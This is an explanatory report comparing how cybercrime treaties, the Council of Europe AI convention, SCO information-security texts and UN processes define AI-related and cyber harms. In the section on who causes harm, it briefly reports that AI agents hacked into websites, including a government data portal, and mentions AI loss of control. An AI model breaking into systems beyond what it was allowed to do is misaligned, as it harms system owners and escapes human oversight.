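# How states define AI-related harms in international agreements, and where they disagree

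## What a definition of harm does in an international agreement

International agreements about dangerous activities, such as treaties on nuclear accidents and computer crime, usually define the harm that the parties want to prevent, punish or hear about in time. Governments negotiating over artificial intelligence also need a definition, but they have not agreed on one. AI-related harm is damage that an agreement attributes to the making, use or failure of an AI system, and governments disagree about which damage counts. Some would count only damage to computers, data and people, while others would add harmful information, foreign influence and the technological dominance of another state.

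Three treaties supply most of the existing wording. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of European states, opened its Convention on Cybercrime for signature in Budapest in 2001. *Has Russia Overplayed Its Hand in UN Cyber Negotiations?* (Pavlova, Painter and Ashton-Hart, 2026) counts 83 countries that have signed on to it. The UN General Assembly adopted a rival, the Convention against Cybercrime, on 24 December 2024. It opened for signature in Hanoi on 25 October 2025, according to the UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC), the secretariat to the negotiations. Diplomats therefore call it the Hanoi Convention. Neither treaty makes AI part of any offence. The third treaty, which the Council of Europe (2024) opened in Vilnius, is the framework convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and it deals only with AI.

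### Scope, crimes, duties and concerns

The AI convention shows how a definition can set the scope of an agreement. Article 3 covers activities in the lifecycle of an AI system that have the potential to interfere with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, so the convention can apply before anyone is harmed. The same article excludes national defence entirely, so a military AI system could kill people by accident without falling under the convention. A party also need not apply the convention where it is protecting its national security interests, and research on systems not yet available for use is excluded unless the testing itself could interfere with rights.

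States also disagreed about scope early in the talks on the Hanoi Convention. One United Nations negotiating text had two competing phrases in square brackets, "cybercrime" and the use of information and communications technologies "for criminal purposes". It also offered three options for the electronic evidence that states would share: evidence of the treaty's own offences, of serious crimes, or of any crime. The widest option would cover far more than the narrowest, since almost any crime now leaves some trace on a phone.

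In a criminal treaty, harm can also be an element of a crime, which a prosecutor has to prove. Article 9 of the Hanoi Convention (*United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*, Council of the European Union print, 2025) obliges states to punish anyone who intentionally and without right damages, deletes, alters or suppresses electronic data, but a state may require that the act result in "serious harm". The Budapest Convention contains the same option, and the Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2001) leaves the meaning of serious harm to each state's own legislation. It suggests that, for interference with a whole computer system, a state might set a minimum amount of damage. Other offences require no damage. The Budapest Convention's drafters thought that breaking into a computer should in principle be illegal in itself, because intruders may steal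 secrets or go on to worse crimes. Opponents objected that some intrusions endanger nothing and that some have exposed weaknesses the owner could then repair. As a compromise, a state may require a further element, such as dishonest intent or the breach of a security measure.

A definition can trigger a duty as well. The clearest model is the *Convention On Early Notification Of A Nuclear Accident* (1986), which states adopted five months after the Chernobyl disaster. Under Article 1, in the Centre for International Law's text, the accident must involve a listed activity, such as running a reactor or storing radioactive waste. Radioactive material must escape or be likely to escape, and the release must have crossed a border, or be capable of crossing one, in a way that "could be of radiological safety significance for another State". The state must then immediately tell the International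 Atomic Energy Agency and the countries that may be affected what happened, when and where. This duty doesn't depend on proof of fault, intent or illness. The convention sets no numerical threshold for "radiological safety significance", so the state that had the accident makes the first judgement. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's page on the *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* lists 136 parties, including a few international organisations.

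The Hanoi Convention attaches a different duty, legal assistance, to the term "serious crime", which Article 2 defines as any offence with a maximum sentence of at least four years in prison. States must help one another collect electronic evidence of such crimes, even when the crimes have nothing else to do with computers. Because the threshold depends on the penalty and not the damage, a legislature can extend the duty to an act by raising the maximum sentence for it.

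Finally, an agreement may mention a concern without creating any duty to address it. The preamble of the Council of Europe's AI convention encourages states to consider wider risks to health, the environment and employment, but no article obliges a party to prevent job losses. A preamble can guide how the articles are read, but it creates no duties itself. A government can therefore consistently accept "harm to society" in a preamble and refuse it as an element of a crime, which would oblige its courts to send people to prison.

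### Treaties, resolutions, declarations and understandings

A treaty binds the states that consent to it, normally by ratifying after they sign, and the gap between signing and ratifying can be long. The Hanoi Convention enters into force only after 40 states become parties. Seventy-two states signed at the ceremony and two more followed, but by May 2026 only Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam had ratified it, as Pavlova and colleagues report. The nuclear convention needed only three states and was in force within about a month.

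Some treaties need a more precise definition of harm than others. Criminal provisions need the most precision, because people must be able to foresee which conduct will be punished. According to the explanatory report to the Budapest Convention, national legislators should be as clear and specific as possible. A duty to notify can have a looser threshold, as long as officials can apply it within hours and with poor information. A framework convention can be looser still. The AI convention, for example, mostly requires each party to "adopt or maintain" measures of its own choosing, scaled to the severity and probability of the damage.

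UN General Assembly resolutions are recommendations and are not binding, except on the UN's internal business. They can still lead to binding agreements, as when a majority vote in 2019 launched the negotiations that produced the Hanoi Convention. Vague wording does little damage to a resolution and may win it votes. When Russia and France put forward competing resolutions on a permanent UN forum for cybersecurity, most states supported both, although Pavlova and colleagues found that the two texts directly contradicted each other in places. Summit declarations, such as the one governments issued at the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in 2023, are political statements, so their signatories can name a danger without defining where it begins.

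Bilateral understandings need the least precision at first, but may need much more later. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a communication channel for emergencies involving AI. The White House announced a channel for "SI incidents" and the Chinese State Council announced one for "AI incidents", according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). SI stands for "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for the technology, and the White House said that both leaders had agreed to use the term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

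The missing definition of "incident" matters more than the difference in name. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asks whether the word covers a stolen model, an intrusion carried out with AI or a market crash, and who would staff each end of the line. The researcher Christopher LaRoche describes a case in the same article that such a channel would have to handle. He argues that if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it is unclear how one government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way. If officials on the two sides disagree about what counts as an incident, one of them may not answer the call.

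Some understandings between states are never written down. After the US and Chinese presidents met in China in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, but no written statement from the talks included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Leaving an understanding loose can be useful. Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, compared the two governments' accounts of an earlier summit, in May 2026, and found that they meant different things by "stability". She calls the result a "mutually useful ambiguity". It gives both sides a reason to keep talking, but not yet a rule that either could apply.

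### What suffers, who causes it, who decides

Governments' positions on harm are easier to compare if one asks what is damaged, who causes the damage, and who decides that it has happened.

The damage may be to computer systems, people, society or the state. The core of the Budapest Convention protects the confidentiality, integrity and availability of systems and data, which roughly means keeping data secret and unaltered and systems usable. Its provisions on fraud and child abuse material protect people. According to Pavlova and colleagues, Russia's first draft for the UN treaty went much further and would have banned using digital data "to mislead the user" and incitement to subversive or "extremist" activities. The injured party in those offences is society or the government itself. The same idea also underlies an agreement of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, the regional body that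 includes Russia and China.

The cybercrime treaties address harm caused by criminals, while Russia's separate proposals for a treaty on information security address harm caused by other states. The AI convention covers public authorities and, less strictly, companies. The hardest cause to cover is the AI system itself. OpenAI, the American AI company, has acknowledged that its autonomous agents hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal, The Straits Times reports. A portal's owner suffers much the same damage whether a person or a program breaks in. But the offence of illegal access requires intent, and the explanatory report leaves the exact meaning of "intentionally" to national interpretation. If no person intended the break-in, there may be no crime even when the damage fits the treaty's description exactly. The same problem is much greater with loss of control,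 in which AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot readily regain control.

Governments usually keep the power to decide what meets a definition. Each party to the Budapest Convention decides what "serious" means, and under the nuclear convention the state that has the accident makes the first judgment. Disputes are sharper when one state accuses another. Russia's concept for an information security treaty would declare "unsubstantiated" attributions of cyberattacks inadmissible. Pavlova and colleagues object that this sets an unrealistically high standard, which could shield a state that sponsors attacks. The clause would also prevent states that accuse Russia from judging the accusation themselves.

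### The vocabulary of cybercrime law

Much of the argument about AI uses terms from cybercrime law. A cyber-dependent crime is possible only with or against a computer system, such as breaking into a hospital's server and deleting patient records. A cyber-enabled crime is an older offence committed through a computer, such as defrauding a pensioner of her savings by e-mail. The European committee that proposed the Budapest Convention made the same distinction in 1996, between offences against computer systems and traditional offences that use them.

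A content offence is the publishing or sharing of forbidden information. Distributing sexual images of children is the standard example, and both cybercrime treaties include it. States agree much less about other content. The drafters of the Budapest Convention considered adding racist propaganda, which had significant support as an offence, but some delegations objected on grounds of free expression. The drafters left it out and, according to the explanatory report, referred the matter to a possible additional protocol.

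Dual criminality is the rule that a state has to help a foreign investigation only if the act is a crime in both countries. Suppose one country punishes insulting its president online with five years in prison and another doesn't punish it. A five-year sentence is long enough to make the insult a "serious crime" under the Hanoi Convention, but Article 40 lets the second country either refuse to hand over the suspect's messages or help anyway. The rule depends on the conduct, so it is satisfied even if one country calls the act "fraud" and the other calls it "theft by deception".

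A rule is technology-neutral when it names the conduct and not the tool. Article 13 of the Hanoi Convention covers dishonestly causing someone to lose property through a deception carried out using a computer system. A caller who imitates a relative's voice with AI to obtain a bank transfer fits that description, although the article does not mention AI. The Council of Europe's *Benefits of acceding*, a page that promotes the Budapest Convention to possible new members, lists neutral language among the main reasons the 2001 treaty is still in use.

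### The main groups of states

Russia has sought a treaty on information security since 1998 and wants binding rules that cover online content. Belarus, North Korea, Nicaragua and Syria under Assad backed its 2023 draft. China often works alongside Russia but has its own agenda on AI. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Xi Jinping urged Washington to join him in addressing AI security risks and keeping the technology under human control. European states built the Budapest Convention and the AI convention around individual rights, and the European Commission has proposed that the EU also join the Hanoi Convention. The United States has stepped back to observer status in the Hanoi process, and Trump opposes global rules that could control or stifle AI, though he accepts a direct channel with Beijing. Many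 developing countries want training, help with investigations, and a fairer share of the internet economy's earnings. China is courting them as well, and in July 2026 it formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mainly from the Global South, according to Asia Times (2026).

These groups are not fixed blocs, because a government's position on harm depends on the forum, the instrument and what the definition would oblige it to do. Some states voted for both the Russian and the French resolutions. Pavlova and colleagues, who advocate a more active Western strategy, name Germany, Japan and Canada among the countries slow to commit to the Hanoi Convention, while the EU institutions push ahead. China praised Russia's concept for a security treaty as a "good foundation" and then had a paragraph on states' responsibility for proxies operating from their territory struck from a UN report.

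It is unclear how much this disagreement matters for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. Can states that do not share a general idea of harm still jointly define the gravest risks of these systems precisely enough for an agreement to work?

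## Information security and cybersecurity: two accounts of what is threatened

Russia and China describe the dangers of digital technology as threats to "information security", while Western governments usually speak of "cybersecurity". The terms sound interchangeable but cover different harms. Cybersecurity, in its usual technical sense, is the protection of the confidentiality, integrity and availability of computer systems and data. Information security, as Russia and China use the term in diplomacy, includes that and also the protection of people, society and the state from the effects of what the systems carry, such as a broadcast or a post. (Engineers often use "information security" as a near-synonym of cybersecurity, which adds to the confusion.)

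The Shanghai Cooperation Organization (SCO) *Agreement on Cooperation in Ensuring International Information Security* gives the broad concept its fullest legal form. The governments of the SCO's six members at the time (China, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Russia, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan) concluded it in Ekaterinburg on 16 June 2009.

### What the 2009 agreement protects

Annex 1 defines information security as a condition in which individuals, society, the state and their interests are safe from threats and from "destructive and other negative impacts in the information space". It describes the information space as the field of activities in which people create, change, transmit, use and store information, with effects on "individual and social consciousness", on infrastructure and on information itself. Because the annex lists consciousness alongside infrastructure and information, a change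 in what people believe can count as damage.

An information war is a confrontation between two or more states in the information space. Its aims include damaging information systems and critical structures, undermining political, economic and social systems, forcing a state into decisions that suit its opponent, and "psychologically manipulating masses of the population" to destabilise society and the state. The English text leaves unclear whether a confrontation needs all of these aims or only one. Information weapons are the technologies, tools and methods that states use for information war, so whether a video-editing program or a social media account is a weapon depends on the user's purpose. *Информационные угрозы и международная информационная безопасность в работе ООН и ШОС*, a comparison of UN and SCO work on the subject by two Russian scholars (Bedaev and Nogmov, 2024), concedes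 that neither a computer nor spyware is literally a weapon, and that the vagueness leaves it unclear what a state may do when attacked.

Article 2 lists six threats, and Annex 2 gives the features of each. Some of them are cybersecurity problems under another name.

| Threat in the 2009 agreement | Main features in Annex 2 | Does cybersecurity cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Information weapons and information war | Disabling defence, transport and communication systems; paralysing government | Yes, where the attack is on systems |
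| Information terrorism | Damaging information resources; blocking media channels; recruitment; propaganda | Partly: the damage and the blocking |
| Cybercrime | Break-ins, viruses, denial-of-service attacks; also fraud, smuggling and drug trafficking | Partly: the attacks on systems |
| Use of a dominant position in the information space | Monopolies in hardware and software; keeping other countries dependent; hidden functions in exported equipment | Only the hidden functions |
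| Information harmful to another state's political and economic systems or its "spiritual, moral and cultural environment" | Distorting the picture of a state; promoting extremism; inciting ethnic or religious strife | No |
| Natural and man-made threats to infrastructure | Disasters that cause systems to fail | Yes |

The annex's description of the third threat includes the usual cybersecurity formula, break-ins that compromise the "integrity, availability and confidentiality of information". SCO governments therefore accept cybersecurity as one part of information security, and the dispute is about the other parts.

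Much of that dispute concerns the fifth threat, which may come from a state, an organisation, a group or a single person, through radio, television or the internet. Annex 2 lists three features of this threat. Two are information that promotes terrorism, separatism or extremism, and incitement to ethnic, racial or religious strife. The third is far wider and covers information that distorts the picture of a state's political and social system, its foreign and domestic policy, important political and social processes, or the values of its population. Although "distorts" suggests falsehood, the annex contains no test of truth, and it does not require that the author meant harm or that any harm followed.

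The agreement does not make any of this a crime. The parties undertake to monitor threats together, exchange information about their laws and work out joint responses, but none of them has to disclose anything that may harm its national interests. Article 4 lets states restrict by law the right to seek and spread information, for national security and public safety. Governments settle disputes about the agreement by consultation, so no court or outside body would decide whether a broadcast had distorted anything.

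### The power grid and the video

Suppose someone plants malicious code in a power grid's control system. The change to the system is a loss of integrity, and if the lights go out, that is also a loss of availability. Cybersecurity covers the attack regardless of who carried it out. The 2009 agreement covers it too, but classifies it by who did it and why. It is information war if a state was attacking another's critical structures, information terrorism if a terrorist group was responsible, and cybercrime if the aim was to extort money. Engineers can establish the damage by examining the system, even if nobody identifies the attacker.

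Suppose someone abroad makes a synthetic video in which an election official appears to admit that the count was rigged, and posts it on a social network on the night of the vote. There is no cybersecurity harm, because nobody has broken into anything or altered any data, and the network works as its owners intended. If the makers had hijacked a television station's account to post the video, cybersecurity would cover the hijacking but not the video. Under the SCO's definitions, the video is a threat in its own right because it distorts the picture of an important political process. If a foreign government made it to destabilise the country, it also comes close to information war, and the software that produced it may be an information weapon.

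The use of AI changes neither result, because neither definition depends on how someone wrote the code or made the video. If the video is genuine, it still falls outside cybersecurity. But a government that denies the fraud could still call the video a distortion, and the agreement gives nobody else the authority to contradict that government.

The two definitions differ on whether to include harm that depends on people believing a message. Code that attacks a power grid damages it whatever people believe, while a video causes harm only if people watch it and believe it. Governments on both sides could agree to warn one another about attacks on power grids and leave the question of videos open. But they would have to name the attacked systems in the text instead of using the term "information security".

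### From a request for definitions to codes of conduct

Russia brought the subject to the UN in 1998 by introducing a draft resolution in the First Committee, the General Assembly's committee on disarmament and security. The Assembly adopted it without a vote as resolution 53/70, according to a fact sheet from the UN disarmament office (UNODA), *Developments in the field of information and telecommunications* (2019). The resolution's text, the UN General Assembly's *Developments in the field of information and telecommunications* (1999), dates its adoption to 4 December 1998. The resolution invited states to send the Secretary-General their views on information security, on the definition of its "basic notions", and on whether international principles were advisable, but it set no rules of conduct.

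Later commentary has misreported Russia's 1998 initiative. The first code of conduct dates from 2011, although Pavlova and colleagues write that Russia tabled one in 1998. The General Assembly adopted the 1998 resolution without a vote, although Bedaev and Nogmov write that the international community did not approve the initiative. These errors matter because in 1998 states agreed only to discuss what information security meant, without accepting Russia's understanding of the term.

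Russia supplied its meaning a year later, in 1999, when it sent the UN a set of principles and a list of threats. *An Analysis of the International Code of Conduct for Information Security* (McKune, 2015) traces the Shanghai Cooperation Organization (SCO) agreement back to these proposals. The threats already included the use of information to undermine other states' political, economic and social systems, and "unauthorized transboundary influence through information". The proposals made little progress at the UN but found support in the SCO. In a June 2006 declaration, SCO heads of state warned that hostile uses of the technology could cause catastrophes comparable to those of weapons of mass destruction (Shanghai Cooperation Organization, 2006). They set up a group of experts to draft a plan of action, which the leaders approved in 2007, and the agreement followed in 2009.

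China, Russia, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan then took the concept back to the UN. They proposed a voluntary code of conduct, drafted as a possible resolution, in the General Assembly's *Letter dated 12 September 2011 from the Permanent Representatives* (2011). States that subscribed would cooperate in curbing information that incites terrorism, secessionism or extremism, and information that undermines other countries' stability or "their spiritual and cultural environment". The second category closely resembles the fifth threat listed in 2009. Subscribing states would also respect the freedom to find and spread information "on the premise of complying with relevant national laws and regulations", so each government could limit that freedom through its own legislation.

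Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan joined the other four in a revised code, which the UN's record lists as *Letter dated 9 January 2015 from the Permanent Representatives* (2015). McKune's line-by-line comparison shows two changes that bear on content. The sponsors replaced the reference to national laws with one to Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN human rights treaty. The article allows restrictions on expression only if the law provides for them and they are necessary for certain purposes, such as protecting national security or other people's reputations. The sponsors also added a pledge not to use the technology to interfere in other states' internal affairs "with the aim of undermining their political, economic and social stability".

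The change did not win Western support. In *Will China and Russia's Updated Code of Conduct Get More Traction*, Grigsby (2015) wrote that the United States and many other Western countries had dismissed the 2011 code as a justification for state control of the internet, and he found no concession to them in the new one. He thought the sponsors were addressing developing and middle-income countries, which had more reason to listen after Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures about American surveillance. Neither code became a General Assembly resolution.

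Russia wanted a treaty as well as the voluntary codes. Its undated *Concept of a Convention on International Information Security*, which cites a UN resolution of December 2010, has almost the same definitions as the SCO agreement but lists eleven threats instead of six. One is sending information across borders in violation of international law and the national legislation of the government involved. Another is spreading falsehoods or withholding facts in order to harm a society's "psychological or spiritual state". This threat requires a harmful purpose, unlike the one in the 2009 annex. But the concept also declares aggressive information warfare a crime against international peace and security. Its definition of information warfare includes mass psychological campaigns, so a propaganda campaign could fall into the same legal category as an attack on a power grid.

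Russia presented a new treaty concept in March 2023, submitted it as a draft that May and circulated an update in December 2024. Pavlova and colleagues report that most UN members opposed such a treaty. Opponents argued that digital tools are hard to classify as weapons because they have both civilian and military uses, and that a new treaty could cast doubt on whether existing law, such as the Geneva Conventions, applies. They also expected Russia and China to ignore the treaty. By May 2026, Russia had not introduced a resolution to open negotiations.

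### What the UN groups agreed

Most of the agreed UN language comes from a series of expert groups, small bodies of government-appointed specialists who worked by consensus. The first met in 2004 and 2005 and ended in deadlock. Bedaev and Nogmov describe an underlying disagreement over terms, in which Russia counted propaganda, unreliable information and psychological effects on users among the threats, while the United States would accept only technological threats to information systems.

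The groups made progress once they turned from that question to how states should behave. In the second group, the United States joined Russia in proposing a framework of voluntary norms and confidence-building measures, according to Pavlova and colleagues. They date this group to 2009–2011, but the UN's catalogue entry for *Developments in the field of information and telecommunications* (2011) indicates that it had finished by 2010. The group of 2012–2013 concluded that international law, and the UN Charter in particular, applies in cyberspace. The next group's report, issued in July 2015, contained eleven voluntary norms of responsible state behaviour. That group noted the SCO states' revised code but did not adopt it. The group of 2016–2017 could not agree on a report.

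Russia then moved the discussion to a forum open to every UN member by initiating the first open-ended working group, which the General Assembly set up on 5 December 2018 through resolution 73/27. The catalogue entry for the UN General Assembly's *Developments in the field of information and telecommunications* (2018) records 119 votes in favour, 46 against and 14 abstentions, whereas the 1998 resolution was adopted without a vote. A sixth expert group worked in parallel until 2021, and a second working group ran from 2021 to 2025. In 2023 the second working group agreed on a global register of contact points, through which governments can exchange information about computer attacks. This is useful even when governments' definitions differ, because their officials need only recognise an attack on a computer.

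The agreed texts have mostly avoided the dispute over terms. Resolution 53/70 uses "information security" without defining it, while a 2009 resolution has "cybersecurity" in its title, and the SCO states cited that resolution in their codes. The expert groups' name uses neither term and refers instead to "information and telecommunications in the context of international security". Each side can read its own concept into that phrase, which has helped to keep the talks going for more than two decades. Because of the same ambiguity, states cannot use any agreed UN text to settle whether the election video is a security threat.

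### Destabilisation or criticism?

Defenders of the broad concept can point to the video. A faked confession on election night could do a country more lasting damage than an hour without electricity, and a definition that covers only the power cut looks arbitrary to a government that fears unrest more than hackers. The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Press release on the SCO member states' initiative* presents the 2015 code as a way to prevent conflicts in the information space by committing states not to interfere in one another's affairs. McKune and Ahmed's *The Contestation and Shaping of Cyber Norms Through China's Internet Sovereignty Agenda* (2018) found that some Chinese writers go further, citing the Arab Spring and the collapse of the Soviet Union as examples of what happens when a state loses control of information. Democratic governments have grievances too, since Russia itself conducted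 operations around the 2016 American election.

The legal part of this case is weaker. International law forbids states to intervene in each other's internal affairs, but in *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986) the International Court of Justice held that intervention is wrongful when it uses coercion. McKune and Ahmed argue that influence alone does not meet this standard. A foreign government that secretly altered the vote count would take the decision away from voters, whereas a misleading video leaves it with them, however badly informed they are. McKune and Ahmed also argue that the rule concerns the acts of states, while the threats that worry Beijing also come from journalists, activists and technology companies. The broad concept is therefore not already part of the law, although its sponsors tend to imply that it is. States could still make the political choice to agree on a stricter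 rule than the court's.

The main objection to such a rule is that a government could treat criticism as a threat. McKune argues that the codes place state sovereignty and regime stability above everything else, and that several SCO states already criminalize legitimate expression. A 2015 SCO exercise in Xiamen shows how the concept can work in practice. McKune and Ahmed recount that officials from the member states rehearsed identifying, locating and arresting people whose posts incited terrorism, separatism and extremism. Few governments would object to such arrests if the posts called for bombings. The worry is about who counts as an extremist, because the founding members have often classed ethnic groups and political opponents as security threats.

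In their defense, the sponsors can point out that the 2015 code affirms that people have the same rights online as offline, and that it takes its restrictions on those rights from a human rights treaty. The Russian Foreign Ministry calls this a balanced approach. But McKune points out that the sponsors quoted the treaty's permitted restrictions and left out the UN Human Rights Committee's interpretation of them. The committee, which is the treaty's expert body, holds that restrictions must be necessary and proportionate and must not endanger the right itself. The code also omits the right to privacy.

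The sponsors' answer is reasonably convincing for incitement to violence, which a government can often show to be a danger to public order, but not for "distorting the picture" of a state's policies. A government might cite national security to suppress a distortion, but Article 19 would require it to show that suppressing that particular statement was necessary. The 2009 agreement has no such requirement. A narrower rule might cover only campaigns that a government runs in secret and knows to be false, but none of the SCO or Russian texts is that narrow.

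### The Global Mechanism and China's paper of July 2026

In late 2025 the General Assembly replaced the temporary groups with a standing body, the Global Mechanism. The UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR (2026), calls it a "permanent, open and inclusive forum" for state-led discussions. It held an organisational session in March 2026 and its first substantive plenary in New York from 20 to 24 July, chaired by Ambassador Egriselda López of El Salvador. UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security* (ICTs are information and communications technologies) lists an agenda inherited from the earlier groups: threats, voluntary norms, international law, confidence-building and help for countries with less capacity.

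The old division reappeared at once. According to the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Всемирный механизм в действии*, Russia's delegate, Alexander Radovitsky, said the greatest danger was the use of the technology to undermine states' sovereignty, violate their territorial integrity and interfere in their internal affairs. Russia and several other countries wanted any new rules to be legally binding, while most Western states, led by the United States, insisted on voluntary ones.

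Governments also disagreed about who could attend. Hakmeh and Kaspar (2026), in *Blocking Experts Will Weaken the UN's New Cyber Rules*, counted 92 non-governmental organisations that had applied to take part. States blocked 50 of them, and Russia alone objected to 43. Any state can block an applicant without giving a reason. According to Kommersant, Russia holds that participants must be objective and that some applicants had made politicised assessments, while European countries turned away some Russian organisations. The exclusions directly affect the argument over definitions because the blocked organisations included digital rights groups, which would be expected to press the objection about criticism.

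The Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa's *Китай представи документ за глобално управление на киберпространството пред ООН* reports that China's delegation presented a position paper at the plenary. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China's Position Paper on Global Cyber Governance In the Digital Intelligent Age* (2026) presents AI first as a danger to computer systems. The ministry warns that AI lowers the threshold for cyberattacks and for conflict between countries, and exposes critical infrastructure to high risk. It says no country should use cyber means to sabotage another's energy, transport, water, financial or public services. It also proposes global standards and a system for testing large AI models and assessing their risk levels, but does not say which risks the tests would measure.

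AI appears again under "digital sovereignty", the claim that each state decides for itself how networks, data and AI are governed on its territory. The ministry wants every country to choose its own AI products and path of development without having to take sides. It also objects to technological monopoly and the deliberate cutting of supply chains, a complaint that goes back to the fourth threat of 2009.

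The Chinese ministry's paper uses the term "cybersecurity" throughout and never "information security", and it has no clause on harmful information or on a country's spiritual and cultural environment. China still controls content, however. Under digital sovereignty it can do so at home without an international definition of harmful content, and it can use the paper's appeal to non-interference against foreign critics. On attacks against power grids, the ministry describes much the same harm as Western governments do, in much the same vocabulary.

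### Differences among the SCO's members

Bedaev and Nogmov credit the SCO's progress to its small membership and its common understanding of information threats. *Information Security Policy in the SCO Member States* (Shcherban, 2025) suggests that members share less of this understanding than the agreement implies. Shcherban compared the members' policies with their positions in an international innovation ranking. The technologically stronger states prioritized cybersecurity, common standards and international cooperation, while the less advanced ones concentrated on domestic political threats. She places Tajikistan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan among the states occupied with internal problems. Rivalries also matter, since Pakistan, India's opponent, develops its digital sector in partnership with China.

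The SCO's two leading members have also promoted different concepts. McKune and Ahmed write that Russia led the organization's work on information security, while China came to prefer "Internet sovereignty", under which each state controls the internet within its borders. India and Pakistan joined only in 2017, so they did not help draft the 2009 agreement and sponsored neither code. McKune and Ahmed also mention some evidence that members have hacked one another, although the agreement forbids attacks on each other's information resources.

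Shcherban's pattern fits China's 2026 paper quite well, since the paper emphasizes infrastructure and testing standards. The pattern fits Russia badly, because she ranks Russia with China as the SCO's undisputed technological leaders, yet Russia's delegate put interference in internal affairs first at the July plenary. Technological strength alone evidently does not determine which harms a government wants an agreement to cover.

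## Which acts count as cybercrime: from the Budapest Convention to the Hanoi Convention

While some diplomats argued over information security in one set of UN meetings, others were negotiating a criminal treaty, where vague wording was a bigger problem. A government can interpret the terms of a voluntary code for itself, but joining a criminal treaty obliges it to write particular offences into its law and help foreign prosecutors investigate them. Three lists of offences, from 2001, 2021 and 2024, show which acts governments were prepared to treat this way.

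### Three lists of offences

The Budapest Convention lists nine offences, in Articles 2 to 10. Five are cyber-dependent: illegal access, illegal interception, interference with data, interference with a system, and misuse of devices, which means making or supplying tools and passwords for use in the other four. The rest are computer-related forgery, computer-related fraud, child pornography (the convention's own term) and copyright infringement. A separate, optional protocol covers racist material.

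In July 2021, Russia presented a draft treaty with a much longer list of offences, 23 according to Digital Watch's *Russia submits a draft new cybercrime convention*. The new ones included drug trafficking, marketing fake medical products, and drawing minors into illegal activities that endanger their lives. The Russian prosecutor general's office also emphasised criminal uses of cryptocurrency, according to TASS's *Russia initiates its draft of int'l convention on countering cybercrime*. Other articles of the draft dealt with content, such as incitement to subversive or extremist activity. *Russia proposed UN cybercrime convention must uphold free speech*, by the free-expression organisation ARTICLE 19, criticised the draft's "blunt and vague provisions" and its failure to define critical terms.

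The Hanoi Convention sets out eleven offences in Articles 7 to 17. The table follows the final text in the European Commission's *Annex 3 to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025) and the side-by-side comparison in the Council of Europe's *Provisions of the draft UN treaty (version 7 August 2024)*.

| Hanoi article | What states must punish | Budapest counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | Entering a computer system without right | Article 2, nearly the same words |
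| 8 | Intercepting non-public transmissions of data | Article 3, nearly the same words |
| 9 | Damaging, deleting, altering or suppressing data | Article 4, nearly the same words |
| 10 | Seriously hindering the functioning of a system | Article 5, nearly the same words |
| 11 | Making, obtaining or supplying tools and passwords for the four offences above | Article 6 |
| 12 | Forging data so that others treat it as authentic for legal purposes | Article 7 |
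| 13 | Theft or fraud through a computer system | Article 8, without the deception of a person |
| 14 | Producing, sharing, accessing or possessing child sexual abuse material | Article 9, limited to visual material |
| 15 | Soliciting or grooming a child for a sexual offence | None |
| 16 | Distributing an adult's intimate images without consent | None |
| 17 | Laundering the proceeds of these crimes | None |

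The Hanoi Convention omits copyright infringement, which the Budapest Convention covers. It also defines fraud more broadly. The Budapest article requires someone to manipulate data or interfere with a system, and a romance scammer who asks a victim for money by e-mail may do neither. Under the Hanoi Convention, deceiving the victim through a computer system and causing her to lose property is enough. The laundering offence is narrower than its wording suggests, because the negotiators added a note limiting it to proceeds of the offences in Articles 7 to 16.

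The convention includes content offences in Articles 14 and 16, but they mainly protect the child or adult in the picture. A court applying them must consider what the image shows and whether the adult consented, not whether the image misled the public or weakened the state. None of the eleven offences would cover the faked election confession discussed above merely because it was false or destabilising.

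### How the content offences dropped out

The General Assembly gave the drafting to an Ad Hoc Committee open to all UN members. It first met on 28 February 2022, four days after Russia invaded Ukraine. *The U.N. Cybercrime Convention Should Not Become a Tool for Political Control* (Bannelier, 2023) recounts how Russia then began to lose influence over the process it had started. Russia still had supporters. China was a partner in its draft, and more than 40 states, including India and several African countries, had sponsored the 2019 resolution that launched the talks.

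The main argument over offences took place in Vienna in January 2023. Delegates began with a consolidated document of 28 offences, and governments proposed two more during the session. Everyone accepted the cyber-dependent crimes and a few well-established cyber-enabled ones, especially those involving child abuse material. Most of the others met resistance because other treaties already covered them or because they threatened human rights.

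Russia, China and other states wanted the treaty to cover "incitement to subversive activities", extremism-related offences and terrorism-related offences. Western and other states strongly opposed all of them. Bannelier, a law professor who observed the talks, points out that these terms have no agreed international definitions, so a government could use them to prosecute its political opponents. After a few days, the plenary, the formal meeting of all delegations, stopped discussing the proposals and left them to informal "facilitator groups". Some states asked for the offences to return in a stronger and wider form.

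China then reopened the question. In 2022 it had suggested in general terms that the treaty should criminalise using the internet to "disseminate harmful information". It waited until the end of the first phase of the Vienna session, when many observers thought the content offences had left the plenary, to propose a draft article on the "dissemination of false information". The chair arranged a second discussion six days later, where a dozen states opposed the article, as did the EU on behalf of its 27 members.

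Bannelier suspects that China was testing how others would react. Opponents could consider false information harmful and still refuse to make it a crime. The EU, for example, had addressed disinformation in June 2022 with a code of practice rather than a binding rule, because it feared that platforms would delete too much. A prosecutor enforcing China's article would have endangered speech more than a platform following a voluntary code.

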